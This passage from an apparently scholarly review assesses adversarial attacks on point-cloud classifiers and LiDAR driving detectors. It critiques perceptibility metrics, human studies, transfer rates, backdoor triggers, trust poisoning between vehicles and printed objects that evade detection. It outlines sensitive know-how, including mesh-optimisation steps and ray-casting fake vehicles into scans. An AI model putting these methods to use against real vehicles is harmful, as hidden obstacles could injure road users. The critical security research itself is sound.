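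Topo-ADV also targets the shape's topology, meaning its connected pieces, loops and cavities. To find these, it links points within a set distance of each other and gradually increases that distance. Loops and cavities appear at one distance and close up at a larger one, and the method treats those that last over the longest range of distances as real structure. The attack first shortens the longest ranges and then lengthens them, while the usual geometric penalties limit changes to the shape.

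Topo-ADV fooled PointNet on 99.86% of ModelNet40 objects, but the topology may contribute little to that result. When Nampoothiry and colleagues switched off both the topological and the geometric terms, leaving only the loss for the wrong label, the success rate was still 99.19%. They also call the altered clouds "geometrically indistinguishable" from the originals. The Chamfer distance they report is only 0.0024, but the Hausdorff distance is 0.23, which is about 60 cm on a car.

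In a comparison of eleven attacks, the ranking depends heavily on the measure. The table below gives results for five of them on ModelNet40. "Curvature" is the change in how much curvature varies across the object, and "spacing" is a score for uneven gaps between points. Lower values of both are better for the attacker.

| Attack | Curvature, PointNet | Spacing, PointNet | Curvature, DGCNN | Spacing, DGCNN |
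|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.297 | 1.02 | 0.292 |
| GeoA3 | 1.71 | 0.292 | 1.03 | 0.289 |
| SI-Adv | 1.46 | 0.306 | 2.32 | 0.556 |
| HiT | 0.47 | 0.288 | 0.19 | 0.287 |
| Topo-ADV | 1.23 | 0.012 | 2.85 | 0.014 |

HiT has the best curvature scores and Topo-ADV the best spacing scores, but Topo-ADV ranks second to last of the eleven attacks on curvature against DGCNN. Nampoothiry and colleagues argue that spacing matters because people are sensitive to irregular density, but they cite no experiment with viewers to support this. Topo-ADV's lead on spacing is also oddly large. On PointNet, the ten older attacks all score between 0.288 and 0.381, and Topo-ADV scores 24 times lower than the best of them, which could partly reflect a difference in how the score was computed.

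### Asking the viewers

Much of the evidence on visibility comes from researchers looking at their own figures. *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (2021) makes the comparison fair by tuning every attack until it succeeds 25% of the time and showing the results side by side, but the researchers themselves judged their points "far less perceptible." Kim and colleagues measure perceptibility by distance, and state in a caption that their altered ScanObjectNN scans can't be told apart from realistic noise.

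Wen and colleagues showed 128 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a picture of an original point cloud next to two altered versions, one made by GeoA3 and one by the attack of Xiang and colleagues. Both versions fooled PointNet. The workers judged the GeoA3 version to look more like the original in 82% of 1,500 trials.

This is direct evidence from people about an attack on a finished classifier, but the workers only compared attacks, so GeoA3 could win every trial and still look wrong to everyone. They also saw still pictures, in which a stray point directly in front of or behind the object is easy to miss. The result is still a useful check on the formulas, because the curvature score in the table above puts Xiang and colleagues' attack well ahead of GeoA3 on PointNet, the reverse of what the workers chose. The attack settings may have differed between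 the two papers, but a score that can reverse the workers' ranking is a poor substitute for human viewers.

Two smaller studies come from research on backdoor attacks. In these, the attacker plants altered examples in the training data so that the model learns to give a chosen label whenever the input contains a certain change, called the trigger. The viewers judged triggers designed for training, so the results apply only indirectly to attacks on a model that is already trained.

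Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, tested a trigger called IRBA, which bends the object smoothly around 16 anchor points. They showed 20 participants a mix of clean and altered clouds and asked them to score, from 1 to 5, how likely the samples were to have been modified. Feng and colleagues also recruited 20 participants, all with a computer science background and some knowledge of machine vision. Each saw ten groups of clouds, drawn from several angles. Each group had one clean cloud, labelled as the reference, and five altered versions in random order, which the participants scored on the same scale. SPBA is Feng and colleagues' own trigger, and IBAPC is an older one that spreads its changes over the whole object.

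| Trigger | Score in Gao and colleagues' study | Score in Feng and colleagues' study | Chamfer distance × 1,000 (Feng and colleagues, ModelNet40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ball of extra points | 4.8 to 4.9 | 4.79 | 4.08 |
| Rotation by 10° | 1.7 to 2.8 | 3.33 | 5.31 |
| IRBA | 1.4 to 2.4 | 4.05 | 18.54 |
| IBAPC | – | 2.76 | 1.52 |
| SPBA | – | 1.53 | 1.08 |

The ranges cover the three collections of objects that Gao and colleagues used. The same IRBA trigger seemed well hidden in their study and fairly obvious in the other one, probably because of whether viewers could compare the altered object with the original. A bent or rotated chair looks ordinary until the viewer sees the original next to it. A ball of loose points looks wrong even without the original, and its score hardly changed between the studies.

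A stronger version of the trigger could also explain the difference, but the reported Chamfer distances are weak evidence for it. IRBA's distance on ModelNet40 is 5.2 thousandths in Gao and colleagues' paper and 18.54 thousandths in Feng and colleagues'. The distance for a 10° rotation, which is the same change in both papers, rises by a similar factor, from 1.3 to 5.31 thousandths. This suggests that the two groups prepared the clouds or calculated the distance differently.

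Four of the five triggers rank in the same order by Chamfer distance as they did with Feng and colleagues' viewers. The exception is the ball, which viewers found the easiest to spot even though its Chamfer distance is smaller than that of the rotation or IRBA. The measure seems to work tolerably for changes spread across the object and fails for compact additions. It can also misrank spread-out changes. On ModelNet10, a ten-class version of the same collection, Gao and colleagues' viewers found the rotation more suspicious than IRBA, although the rotation's Chamfer distance was about a quarter of IRBA's.

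Neither paper reports a score for clean clouds, so it's hard to say whether SPBA's 1.53 means that people noticed nothing. Viewers who expect tampering might give an untouched cloud 1.5 as well. Small differences between triggers don't mean much either, given 20 participants and no information on how widely the scores varied.

### When people misread the cloud too

Deletion raises the opposite problem because the altered scan may fool a person too. Zheng and colleagues write that removing the 5% of points with the highest saliency scores, about 51 out of 1,024, can change the model's answer and "even can trick human vision", though this is their own reading of the pictures. If they are right, some of these scans don't fit the usual definition of an adversarial example, which assumes that the original label is still correct and that a person would still give it.

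If most people no longer recognize a lamp without its base, training a better classifier might not help, because the scan may no longer contain the information needed to identify the lamp.

On a road, the correct output is clearer. A pedestrian whose points have disappeared from the scan is still there, and a detector that misses the pedestrian is dangerously wrong, whether or not a person could see the pedestrian in the scan. Human judgment can still help diagnose the failure. If people can see a pedestrian in the remaining points, the model has a weakness that better training might fix. If they can't, the system needs another source of information, such as an earlier scan or a camera.

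Asking people to name the object in an altered cloud would distinguish these two cases, but all three studies above asked about similarity or signs of tampering instead.

### Who would be looking?

Imperceptibility to humans matters only if someone looks at the points, and nobody does in a moving vehicle. The sensor produces about 36,000 scans an hour, and the vehicle acts on them immediately. An attacker who can edit that stream has to get past whatever programs check it, but doesn't have to make the scans look normal to a person.

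**People who label training data** do look at individual scans, and the backdoor studies resemble this situation most. Gao and colleagues imagine a car maker that buys a dataset from outside. An annotator there would have no untouched copy to compare with, so the lower scores for IRBA in their study are probably the more relevant ones. However, their attack also changes labels, and on ModelNet40 it marks clouds of other objects as toilets. An annotator who checks labels should notice an airplane marked as a toilet, however well the trigger is hidden, but the study's participants judged only shapes. In Feng and colleagues' threat model, the attacker also controls the training process, so it is even less clear who would inspect the data.

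Because map-makers merge many scans of the same street, altering one scan would have little effect on the map. If the attacker repeated the change in every scan, an editor would have more chances to notice it. After an accident, investigators may closely examine a few seconds of recorded scans. A subtle edit could hide the cause of the crash from them. Their examination could help find the attacker, but it comes too late to prevent the harm.

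Automatic checks and human viewers catch different triggers. Feng and colleagues removed outlier points from clouds with each trigger before a PointNet++ classifier processed them. The ball's success rate fell from 98.9% to 46.5%. No other trigger lost more than 2 percentage points, not even IRBA, which the viewers had found almost as suspicious as the ball. PointCRT detects altered samples by testing how stable the model's answers are when the cloud is corrupted. Its F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) was 93 out of 100 for IBAPC but only 73 for the rotation, which people noticed more easily.

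A road scan also allows checks that don't apply to a ModelNet40 object. The sensor fires each pulse in a known direction, so a real change in the scene can move a point only along its beam. A point that slides sideways across a surface, as in Topo-ADV, could end up between beams, where the sensor takes no measurements. A person would hardly notice this, but a program given the scan pattern could test for it.

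Methods that match curvature would also have little surface detail to match at a distance. With the scan geometry described earlier, the roughly 110 points on the rear of a car 50 m away are about 12 cm apart horizontally and 27 cm vertically, which is too coarse to show a smooth panel or a spike of a few centimetres. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks leave out the uneven density and sensor noise of real scans.

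Some false scans contain no visible sign of tampering. Zhang and colleagues' replayed vehicles have the curvature, spacing and outline of real cars, although anyone standing on the street could see that the lane was empty.

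## When could an attacker edit a scan directly, and what must they know?

An attacker who edits stored points can control every coordinate, but must first gain access to the data. In a vehicle, an attacker with enough access to shift a few points by a centimetre can usually also delete a whole car from the scan.

| Where the points change | Access the attacker needs | Is an adversarial example necessary? |
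|---|---|---|
| Sensor or its firmware | Malicious code on the sensor | No |
| Vehicle's internal network | Control of the link between sensor and computer | No |
| Uploaded files | A user account | Often |
| Data shared between vehicles | Control of one participating vehicle | Rarely, except for feature maps |

In *黃仁勳合作夥伴禾賽陷國安爭議！美方憂中國光達成下一個華為*, 段 relays a July 2026 CNBC report that researchers at Duke University simulated an attack that manipulated a LiDAR through firmware or malware, making the driving system register obstacles that weren't there or miss real ones. Such an attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector, because the malicious code can replace the distance to a car with the distance to the road behind it, or insert a recorded car. The chief executive of Hesai, a large Chinese LiDAR maker, responds that driving systems check LiDAR against cameras and radar.

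American worries about Chinese-made LiDAR are mostly about spying and the disabling of many sensors at once, rather than edited scans. *Урядова лабораторія США перевіряє китайські лідари на наявність вразливостей безпеки* (Сизов, 2026) relays an August 2026 TechCrunch report, based on two anonymous sources, that Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, was examining whether these sensors pose a security risk. The laboratory declined to discuss the project, and one or more electric or self-driving vehicle companies are reportedly paying for it. Cadena 3's *Un laboratorio del gobierno de EE.UU. investiga el lidar chino* lists spying and mass disabling as the main fears, and describes mass disabling as only a concern so far. One person voicing both fears runs Innoviz, a competing LiDAR maker. The closest precedent was an accident in 2024, when vehicles with Hesai sensors stopped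 working for a day because the company had not allowed for the leap year. These reports give no evidence that anyone has altered points in a vehicle.

An attacker on the vehicle's internal network has to intercept and replace every scan within a tenth of a second. This requires a foothold in the vehicle and a link that doesn't verify where its data came from. An attacker with both can blank out a region or resend an old scan. Depending on how the vehicle separates its systems, the same foothold might also let the attacker send false driving commands, which would leave little reason to edit scans.

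File uploads are the setting closest to the ModelNet40 experiments. Suppose a service identifies scanned parts or builds maps from scans that users contribute. The attacker is an ordinary user who has full control of the file but none over the model. An adversarial example makes sense here because the object may have to remain usable, and deleting half of it would defeat the purpose.

Vehicles can also share what they perceive, which is called collaborative perception. They may send raw scans, feature maps that their networks compute from the scans, or bounding boxes for detected objects. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises how a dishonest participant can falsify each of these. To falsify a raw scan, the attacker can use ray casting to calculate where the sensor's beams would land if a false object were present or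 a real one absent. This requires no access to the receiving model. To falsify bounding boxes, the attacker can add or omit one. Feature maps are harder to forge by hand because their numbers have no obvious meaning, so an optimised change is more useful there.

### Turning the defence on an honest car

Collaborating vehicles can protect themselves by comparing reports. If three vehicles report a car and a fourth reports an empty lane, the defence lowers its trust in the fourth and may ignore its data. Liu and colleagues found that an outsider can exploit this without sending any messages, in an attack they call TrustFlip. The attacker puts an object on the road that detectors tend to recognise as a vehicle from the side but miss from directly behind. All the cars report honestly, but the car behind reports nothing while the others report a vehicle, so the defence lowers its trust in the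 car behind.

The attacker doesn't compromise any vehicle, but needs full knowledge of the detector, the defence and its thresholds to design the object. On the road, the attacker only has to see roughly where the vehicles are and keep the object in front of the victim, for example by towing it. The victim must stay within a cone of about 5° behind the object, though it can drift out for some scans. Liu and colleagues left out systems that share raw scans, partly because few existing defences cover them.

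They tested the attack mainly on OPV2V, a simulated dataset with 430 scenarios of ten scans each and two to five connected vehicles. These are the results for one of their three objects, a car with a reshaped rear:

| Defence | Victim penalised, ordinary car | Victim penalised, TrustFlip | Average precision, ordinary car | Average precision, TrustFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | 12.9% | 87.8% | 87.1 | 83.0 |
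| MADE | 9.9% | 52.1% | 87.4 | 81.6 |
| LUCIA | 31.7% | 32.9% | 80.8 | 74.8 |

MATE updates its trust over ten scans by checking which tracked objects each vehicle reports, so its rate is per sequence. The other two compare feature maps, and their rates are per scan.

The paper's two headline results, a success rate of 88% and a loss of 6.0 points of average precision, come from different defences. The 6-point loss occurred with LUCIA, which penalised the victim barely more often than it did without an attack. Much of that loss probably came from the object being hard to detect, and little from misplaced trust. For comparison, excluding the victim from every scan, with no adversarial object present, lowered average precision by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the detector.

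The effect was smaller on V2X-Real, which uses recorded scans from real sensors. MATE penalised the victim in 55.2% of cases there, but also in 27.8% of cases with an ordinary car. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noisy tracking, which breaks up the evidence against the victim and creates unrelated disagreements. They also built full-size prototypes of two simpler objects and scanned them on a closed road with everything parked. As intended, a detector missed both objects from behind and found them from the side. The trust results, however, come from the two datasets, not from this physical test.

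LUCIA's resistance isn't very reassuring, because LUCIA barely reacted even when Liu and colleagues replaced all of the object's points in the victim's scan with points on the ground. It would presumably also fail to detect a dishonest vehicle that hid one object. Liu and colleagues see this as a general dilemma, since a defence that reacts to small falsifications will also react to honest disagreements of the same size.

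Their remedy, TrustReflect, has each vehicle first run the defence on its own data and declare any suspicious region uncertain. The others then leave that region out when they judge the vehicle's honesty. This brought MATE's 87.8% down to 28.6%. However, a dishonest vehicle could also declare a region uncertain, which would let it keep its trust while withholding a pedestrian that only it can see. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a vehicle could hide data this way, but exclude such behaviour from their threat model.

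### With the gradient, or only the answers

*LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool that illustrates the difference between white-box and black-box access. The tool communicates with a model through three web endpoints. One describes the model, one returns its output for a submitted scan, and one returns the gradient, which only white-box attacks use.

Even with full access to a road-scene detector, an attacker may fall well short of disabling it. When a white-box attack moved each point in KITTI scans by up to 10 cm, PointPillars kept only 10.6% of its original detection score, but SECOND, which divides the scene into small boxes instead of columns, kept 65.5%.

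For the black-box test, Gkillas and colleagues used LiDAttack, which uses a genetic algorithm to search for 20 harmful points within half a metre of a target's box. The algorithm tries many candidate sets of points, keeps the ones that hurt the detector most, and recombines and alters them to produce the next round. With at most 1,000 queries per target, LiDAttack lowered SECOND's score from 70.4 to 52.5, a loss of about a quarter. White-box injection of 300 points lowered SECOND's score by 28% to 35%. The set-ups differ too much for a precise comparison, but an attacker can do substantial damage without the gradient.

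Gkillas and colleagues describe white-box attacks as an upper bound on the risk, but their own results for segmentation, which labels every point in a scan, contradict this. Under the same limit on the size of the change, the white-box attack lowered the LENet network's score from 64.7 to 38.3, while a black-box attack with 1,000 queries lowered it to 19.5. An attacker with full access could also run the black-box attack, so the worst case is 19.5 or lower. A model may therefore withstand a white-box attack only because that attack was weak.

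An attacker could realistically make a thousand queries to an upload service that doesn't limit them, or to a copy of the model on a test bench. This is much less realistic against a passing car, because the attacker would have to submit altered versions of one scan and see the detector's output each time, while the car's scans keep changing and its outputs stay inside the vehicle.

### Attacking one model to fool another

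An attacker who can neither inspect nor query the target model can design the attack on a substitute model and hope it transfers. The two models may combine points very differently, as PointNet and DGCNN do, so a change that exploits one network's method may have little effect on the other.

Nampoothiry and colleagues tested Topo-ADV in both directions between these networks. The attack alters a shape's loops and cavities. The table shows how often the target gave any wrong label on ModelNet40. Figures for the earlier attacks come from the PF-Attack paper.

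| Attack | Designed on DGCNN, tested on PointNet | Designed on PointNet, tested on DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| GeoA3 | 4.4% | 7.2% |
| KNN | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| Xiang and colleagues | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| AdvPC | 19.6% | 22.4% |
| Topo-ADV | 21.2% | 22.9% |
| PF-Attack | 21.3% | 24.8% |

Topo-ADV almost always succeeded against the network it was designed for, but failed almost four times out of five against the other. A stricter limit may explain part of the drop, because points could move by up to 0.55 in the main experiments and only 0.18 in the transfer tests. But 0.18 is still nearly half a metre on a full-sized car. GeoA3, which also reached 100% on its own PointNet, succeeded only 7.2% of the time on DGCNN. A white-box score near 100% therefore shows that an attack works against one set of network parameters, but is little help in predicting whether it will work against an unknown model.

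Newer attacks transfer considerably better. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CoSA, which succeeded in 39.7% of cases from DGCNN to PointNet and 55.1% from PointNet to DGCNN, also with a limit of 0.18. PF-Attack scores the same in the paper's comparison as in the table above, which makes the improvement over Topo-ADV more credible. Across all twelve pairings of four classifiers, CoSA's success rate ranged from 33% to 74%. On the real indoor scans of ScanObjectNN, it ranged from 54% to 81%.

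CoSA compresses the cloud into 384 numbers instead of moving its points directly, and describes the result as a mixture of five typical shapes from the same class, such as five typical chairs. The attack then changes these shapes along three shared directions and converts the result back into points. Tang and colleagues argue that this limits the attack to shape features that matter to many networks, rather than the peculiarities of one. The transfer rate from PointNet to DGCNN was 27.4% without the typical shapes or the shared directions. Using the typical shapes alone raised it to 52.3%, which was most of the gain. Some of that gain may have come from rebuilding the object out of five typical shapes, which loses detail even before the attack changes anything.

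CoSA's better transfer also requires a larger change to the point cloud. Its Chamfer distance is about 43 times that of Xiang and colleagues' attack, though lower than PF-Attack's.

Outlier removal worked well against older attacks but did not lower CoSA's success rate on DGCNN, which was 55.1% without the filter and 55.2% with it. The filter seems to cause errors of its own, because the success rate of Xiang and colleagues' attack rose from 1.4% to 11.5% when Tang and colleagues applied the filter. It may therefore have stopped some of CoSA's attacks while causing other errors. Adversarial training, in which the model also learns from attacked examples, reduced CoSA's success rate to 30.1%.

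These tests still favor the attacker. The substitute and target models learned the same categories from the same collection of objects, and any wrong label counted as a success. Someone attacking a commercial system would have to guess its training data as well as its design.

### Why a sensor would not record these clouds

A real LiDAR could not produce most of these clouds, even if they transferred better. The optimisation can change each point's x, y and z independently, whereas a real change in the scene can move a point only along its beam. With the Waymo scan geometry, neighbouring measurements on a surface 20 m away are about 5 cm apart horizontally and 11 cm vertically, so moving a point 2 cm sideways puts it where no beam went.

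An attacker who adds points faces a different problem. In a scan with one return per pulse, each direction can hold only one point, so a new point has to replace an existing one unless that beam had produced no echo. Xiang and colleagues added clusters of 32 points and left the original object complete. If such a cluster hung between the sensor and the object, its points would block up to 32 beams and leave small gaps in the object behind it. A sensor that records two returns can sometimes capture both surfaces when a beam clips an edge, but not when a solid surface blocks the whole beam. ModelNet40 objects break the one-point-per-direction rule even before an attack, because they have points on every side.

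Deleting points is easier to reconcile with a real scan, since dark or shiny surfaces sometimes return too little light to detect. But if the object were actually gone, the scan should show whatever was behind it instead of a hole.

An attacker might try to manufacture the altered shape and have the sensor scan it. The new scan would not reproduce the optimised points, because the sensor's scan pattern determines where the beams land. The beams would also land in different places on each scan, since a vehicle at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m between scans. An attack that depends on 1,024 exact positions would have to still work on a new sample of the surface, with measurement noise added.

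Some of the least visible digital attacks are especially unsuited to being manufactured as physical objects. To the extent that Topo-ADV keeps points on the original surface, an object made from its output would have that same surface, so a scan of it would look like a scan of the original.

Materials matter as well, because many detectors also use the strength of the reflected light. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) write in *MOBA* that digital triggers often fail in the real world because their designers ignore how materials reflect laser light. Their own reflective trigger, however, is designed for a different threat, poisoning training data, which Parsons and Li (2026) also study in *MIRAGE*.

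An attacker who can edit the scan data can avoid the geometric problems with ray casting. They place a complete virtual car in the scene, calculate where each beam would first hit something, and delete the points the car would hide. The resulting scan has plausible beam directions and occlusion, and the attack doesn't need to exploit a weakness in the detector. An attacker without access to the data has to change what the beams physically hit, and choose a shape that still works when the sensor samples it differently in every scan.

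## Can a physical object be shaped so that its scan fools a detector?

Researchers have designed solid objects that a detector misses, and others that hide the car or person carrying them. The sensor works normally in these attacks, and every point it records lies on a real surface.

### From a mesh to a missed detection

The object begins as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles that meet at corners called vertices. The attacker moves only the vertices, and a simulation works out which points the sensor would record. Each round has four steps:

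1. Place the mesh in a recorded road scan, for example on the roof of a car.
2. For every laser direction near the mesh, calculate where the beam would first hit a triangle. Add a point there, and delete any background point that the object now blocks.
3. Run the detector on the new scan and note its confidence in each box that overlaps the target.
4. Calculate how a small movement of each vertex would change those confidences, and move the vertices so that the confidences fall.

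The attacker repeats this for many positions and angles, often across many scenes, and optimises the average result. Without averaging, the shape might work for only one set of beams and fail in the next scan.

Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, minimise

average over scans of [ Σ −overlap · ln(1 − s) ] + λ · Σ ‖v − m(v)‖².

The first sum covers every box whose confidence s and overlap with the true box both exceed 0.1. A box with an overlap of 0.8 contributes 1.84 at 90% confidence and 0.08 at 10%. The attack has to suppress all of these boxes, because the detector would otherwise output the next best one. In the second sum, v is the position of a vertex and m(v) is the average position of its neighbours, so this term penalises spikes and sharp creases. A separate limit keeps the object within a space 1.4 m long, 1.4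 m wide and 1 m high.

Step 4 is hard to apply to detectors that begin by counting the points in each grid cell, because the counts have no useful gradient. One solution is to let each point count partly towards several neighbouring cells during the optimisation. Another is to use a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient, as LiDAttack does. Tu and colleagues compared the two approaches on one detector and found that they performed about equally well.

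### A reshaped box on the road

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*. Their attack, LiDAR-Adv, reshaped a cube until Apollo 2.0, Baidu's open-source driving system, no longer detected it. In simulation, a 50 cm object succeeded in 32 of 45 combinations of position and angle (71%), and a 75 cm object in 23 of 45 (51%). The larger object probably did worse because more beams hit it. A search without gradients reached 62% for the smaller object and 36% for the larger.

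They also printed an object and recorded it with a real 64-beam LiDAR on a moving car. Apollo missed the object in all 36 scans, but also missed an ordinary box in 6 of 18. The difference suggests that the shape mattered. However, consecutive scans of the same object resemble each other, so 36 scans are much weaker evidence than 36 separate tests. They also analysed each scan separately and did not test whether Apollo's tracker would have found the object over time.

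### One cone against two sensors

A camera might still detect an object that the LiDAR detector misses, so several of the same researchers designed MSF-ADV, an attack on both sensors. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested it on newer versions of Apollo and on Autoware.AI, another open-source driving system. Both systems run separate networks on the images and the scans, then combine the detections by fixed rules, so an object that both networks miss goes undetected.

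MSF-ADV changes only the object's shape, which affects both the camera image and the scan. At each step, the attack simulates both sensors from their actual positions on the vehicle and adjusts the shape to lower the two detection networks' combined confidence. No vertex may move more than 2 cm along any axis, so a traffic cone ends up looking slightly worn. The attacker needs full knowledge of both networks, along with images and scans of the road where the object will stand.

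| Test | Ordinary object | Shaped object |
|---|---|---|
| Cone or bench, simulated in 100 recorded scenes | Found in all | Missed in all |
| Toy car, simulated in 100 recorded scenes | Found in all | Missed in 91 to 97 |
| Printed 75 cm cube, full size, LiDAR only | Found in 84 of 99 scans | Missed in 107 of 108 scans |
| Printed cone, about one-seventh size, both sensors | Found at 19 of 20 positions | Missed at 18 of 20 positions |
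| Cone in a driving simulator, both sensors | 0 crashes in 100 runs | 100 crashes in 100 runs |

In the two-sensor tests, an object counts as missed only if both networks fail to detect it. The first two rows show perfect detection of ordinary objects because Cao and colleagues used only scenes in which the systems detected them.

The optimisation matters, since random dents of about the same average size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes. The optimised cone still went undetected in 76% of scenes when the limit on movement was 0.5 cm instead of 2 cm. Toy cars designed for one combination of networks worked against other combinations about 75% of the time, but these combinations often shared one of their two networks.

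The physical evidence is more limited than the table might suggest. A full-size object has been tested with a real LiDAR but not with a camera. The two-sensor test used a miniature cone on a paper road, an iPhone and a 16-beam LiDAR whose points were scaled up afterwards. All 20 positions corresponded to a cone 3 to 3.5 m from the vehicle, in an area that Cao and colleagues chose because the networks detected the normal cone most reliably there. A vehicle at 50 km/h covers 3.5 m in a quarter of a second, so it could not stop in time even if it detected the cone. The evidence for longer distances comes from simulation, where the cone's average success rate between 5 and 35 m was above 95%, and about 80% without averaging over positions and angles.

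The crashes also happened in simulation, with Apollo driving at 30 km/h on a single-lane road. But they show that the misses lasted long enough to cause a collision, because both networks missed the cone in every frame of the approach.

Cao and colleagues surveyed 105 people with driving experience on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test whether their adversarial traffic cone looks suspicious. They inserted four red cones into two road photographs, each at a near and a far position. One cone was normal, one was adversarial, and two were ordinary cones with broken shapes. About 60% of participants accepted the adversarial cone as a valid traffic cone, roughly the same share as for the normal one, and fewer accepted the broken cones. When asked which cone had the most anomalous shape, participants picked the adversarial one least often.

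The normal cone's result makes the study less convincing. If about 40% of people rejected an ordinary cone, the inserted objects probably looked artificial, which could have hidden a difference between the normal and adversarial shapes. The question was also whether the object was a valid cone, and a valid cone can still be suspicious in the middle of a lane. Still, the study tests the kind of visibility that matters for a physical attack. A human driver would avoid the cone either way, so the disguise mainly makes it less likely that someone removes it.

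### Hiding the car under the cargo

Tu and colleagues put the object on a car's roof instead and tried to hide the whole car. They optimised a single shape over thousands of cars from KITTI, so it did not have to be redesigned for each scene. All their results are simulated.

The paper's headline success rate of 80% comes from one version of PIXOR, a detector that views the scene from above. An attempt succeeded if the detector found the car before the object was there, but afterwards produced no box with an overlap above 0.7. These are the results for three of the detectors:

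| Object designed on | Tested on PIXOR | Tested on PointRCNN | Tested on PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77.3% | 20.1% | 8.2% |
| PointRCNN | 33.3% | 32.3% | 20.5% |
| PointPillars | 54.9% | 28.4% | 57.5% |

Tu and colleagues found that the attack almost never worked on PointRCNN, which proposes a box from every point, when the car was close to the sensor and so had many points. The attack became more effective farther away. In the earlier example, the parked car would therefore reappear as the vehicle approached it. The average of 32.3% doesn't show whether it would reappear far enough away for the vehicle to brake in time.

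The object designed on PIXOR hid only 8.2% of cars from PointPillars. The success rate could fall to 54% even between two copies of PIXOR that differed only in their random starting values. So an attacker who doesn't know the detector can't count on a success rate close to 80%.

Tu and colleagues also tested ordinary objects that people might carry on a roof. They first used them unchanged, then let the optimisation move each vertex by up to 3 cm. PIXOR lost the car in the following shares of cases:

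| Rooftop object | Unchanged | Optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% |
| Bike | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% |

The optimisation could also rotate the objects freely and shift them by up to 10 cm, so some of the improvement may come from the couch's angle rather than its shape. The unchanged objects are a safety problem even without an attacker, because people carry things like canoes on their car roofs for ordinary reasons.

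### What the 2025 re-examination found

By 2025, few groups had shared their code, and differences in equipment made their results hard to compare. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, separated the attack into parts that researchers can vary independently, such as the starting shape, its position and the loss. They then re-ran the rooftop attack on five detectors and compared it with a plain sphere of the original size.

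Unlike Tu and colleagues' rate, their attack success rate is the relative fall in average precision, so a drop from 80 to 60 counts as 25%, whatever share of the cars disappeared. They calculate it for the full 3D boxes and for the boxes' outlines seen from above. The 3D version can exaggerate the effect of a rooftop attack. If a detector draws one box around a 1.77 m high car and a 1 m high object on its roof, the overlap with the true box is only 0.64, which is below the threshold of 0.7 even though the detector has found the car.

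For PointPillars on KITTI, the sphere lowered the 3D score by 26%, and Cheng and colleagues' optimised object lowered it by 44%. The bird's-eye-view score fell by only 7% and 23%, respectively. The optimised object still has a real effect on the bird's-eye-view score, but it is far from hiding most cars.

The next table gives the same kind of drop for the other four detectors. Cheng and colleagues optimised the shapes on KITTI and tested them on simulated scans from CARLA, a driving simulator. The 2020 method is Tu and colleagues' method with its original settings.

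| Detector | KITTI: sphere | KITTI: 2020 method | KITTI: 2025 method | CARLA: sphere | CARLA: 2020 method | CARLA: 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 10.2% | 15.5% | 23.9% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 41.8% |
| PV-RCNN | 6.5% | 2.3% | 14.0% | 37.9% | 25.4% | 35.5% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 1.2% | 13.1% | 15.0% | 29.1% | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| SECOND | 1.3% | 3.3% | 7.8% | 43.9% | 38.8% | 43.0% |

On KITTI, the optimised shapes usually did more damage than the sphere, which supports part of the 2020 finding. On PV-RCNN, however, the older method produced a shape that did less damage than the sphere it started from. Cheng and colleagues improved on that method mainly by changing the loss. Their loss multiplies a box's confidence by its overlap with the car and, for detectors that propose boxes and then refine them, does the same for the refined boxes.

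On CARLA, however, the optimised shape mostly lost its advantage, and the plain sphere did as well or slightly better on three of the four detectors. Detectors trained on KITTI seemed to have trouble with any large object on a simulated car, almost regardless of its exact shape. The labels may also have affected the size of the drops. CARLA's data came without boxes, so Cheng and colleagues used each detector's output on the untouched scans as the correct answer.

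Transfer between detectors was just as uneven. Objects optimised on Voxel R-CNN lowered PointPillars' score measured from above by about 7%, the same as the sphere. But an object optimised on PointRCNN lowered PointPillars' 3D score by 57%, more than any object optimised on PointPillars itself, so the white-box result was not an upper bound, as in the earlier segmentation tests. Only a larger area seen from above consistently helped transfer, at least for scores measured from above. This also suggests that bulk matters more than fine detail when the attacker doesn't know the detector.

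Cheng and colleagues next tested PointPillars in simulated traffic. When another car cut into the lane, the average precision was 0.61 with nothing on the roof, 0.58 with a sphere, 0.55 with the 2020 method and 0.33 with the new one. Here the new shape clearly did better than the sphere. After they added random noise to the scans, the sphere reduced the score from 0.73 to 0.41 and the new shape reduced it to 0.19. Oddly, the noise had improved detection of the car with nothing on its roof, so small differences in this test are hard to interpret. The scores measure detection and don't show how often a vehicle would crash.

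In the physical test, a second car with a LiDAR scanned a printed object on a small car. Cheng and colleagues present this as a successful transfer from simulation to reality, but they show only a picture and give no number of trials or success rate. They also set the strength of every reflection to zero in the main experiments. A detector that uses reflection strength might respond differently to printed plastic than to painted metal, but the study doesn't establish whether it would.

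### Pedestrians and what they carry

Printing a human-sized object is expensive. In *OBJVANISH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid that expense by searching for combinations of ordinary objects that a pedestrian could carry. They based the search on a simulated study of why detectors miss pedestrians. In three CARLA scenes, six detectors found 76% to 96% of unaltered pedestrians, but only 10% to 38% of those combined with other objects. Changing the pedestrian's own shape or reflection strength affected most of the detectors less.

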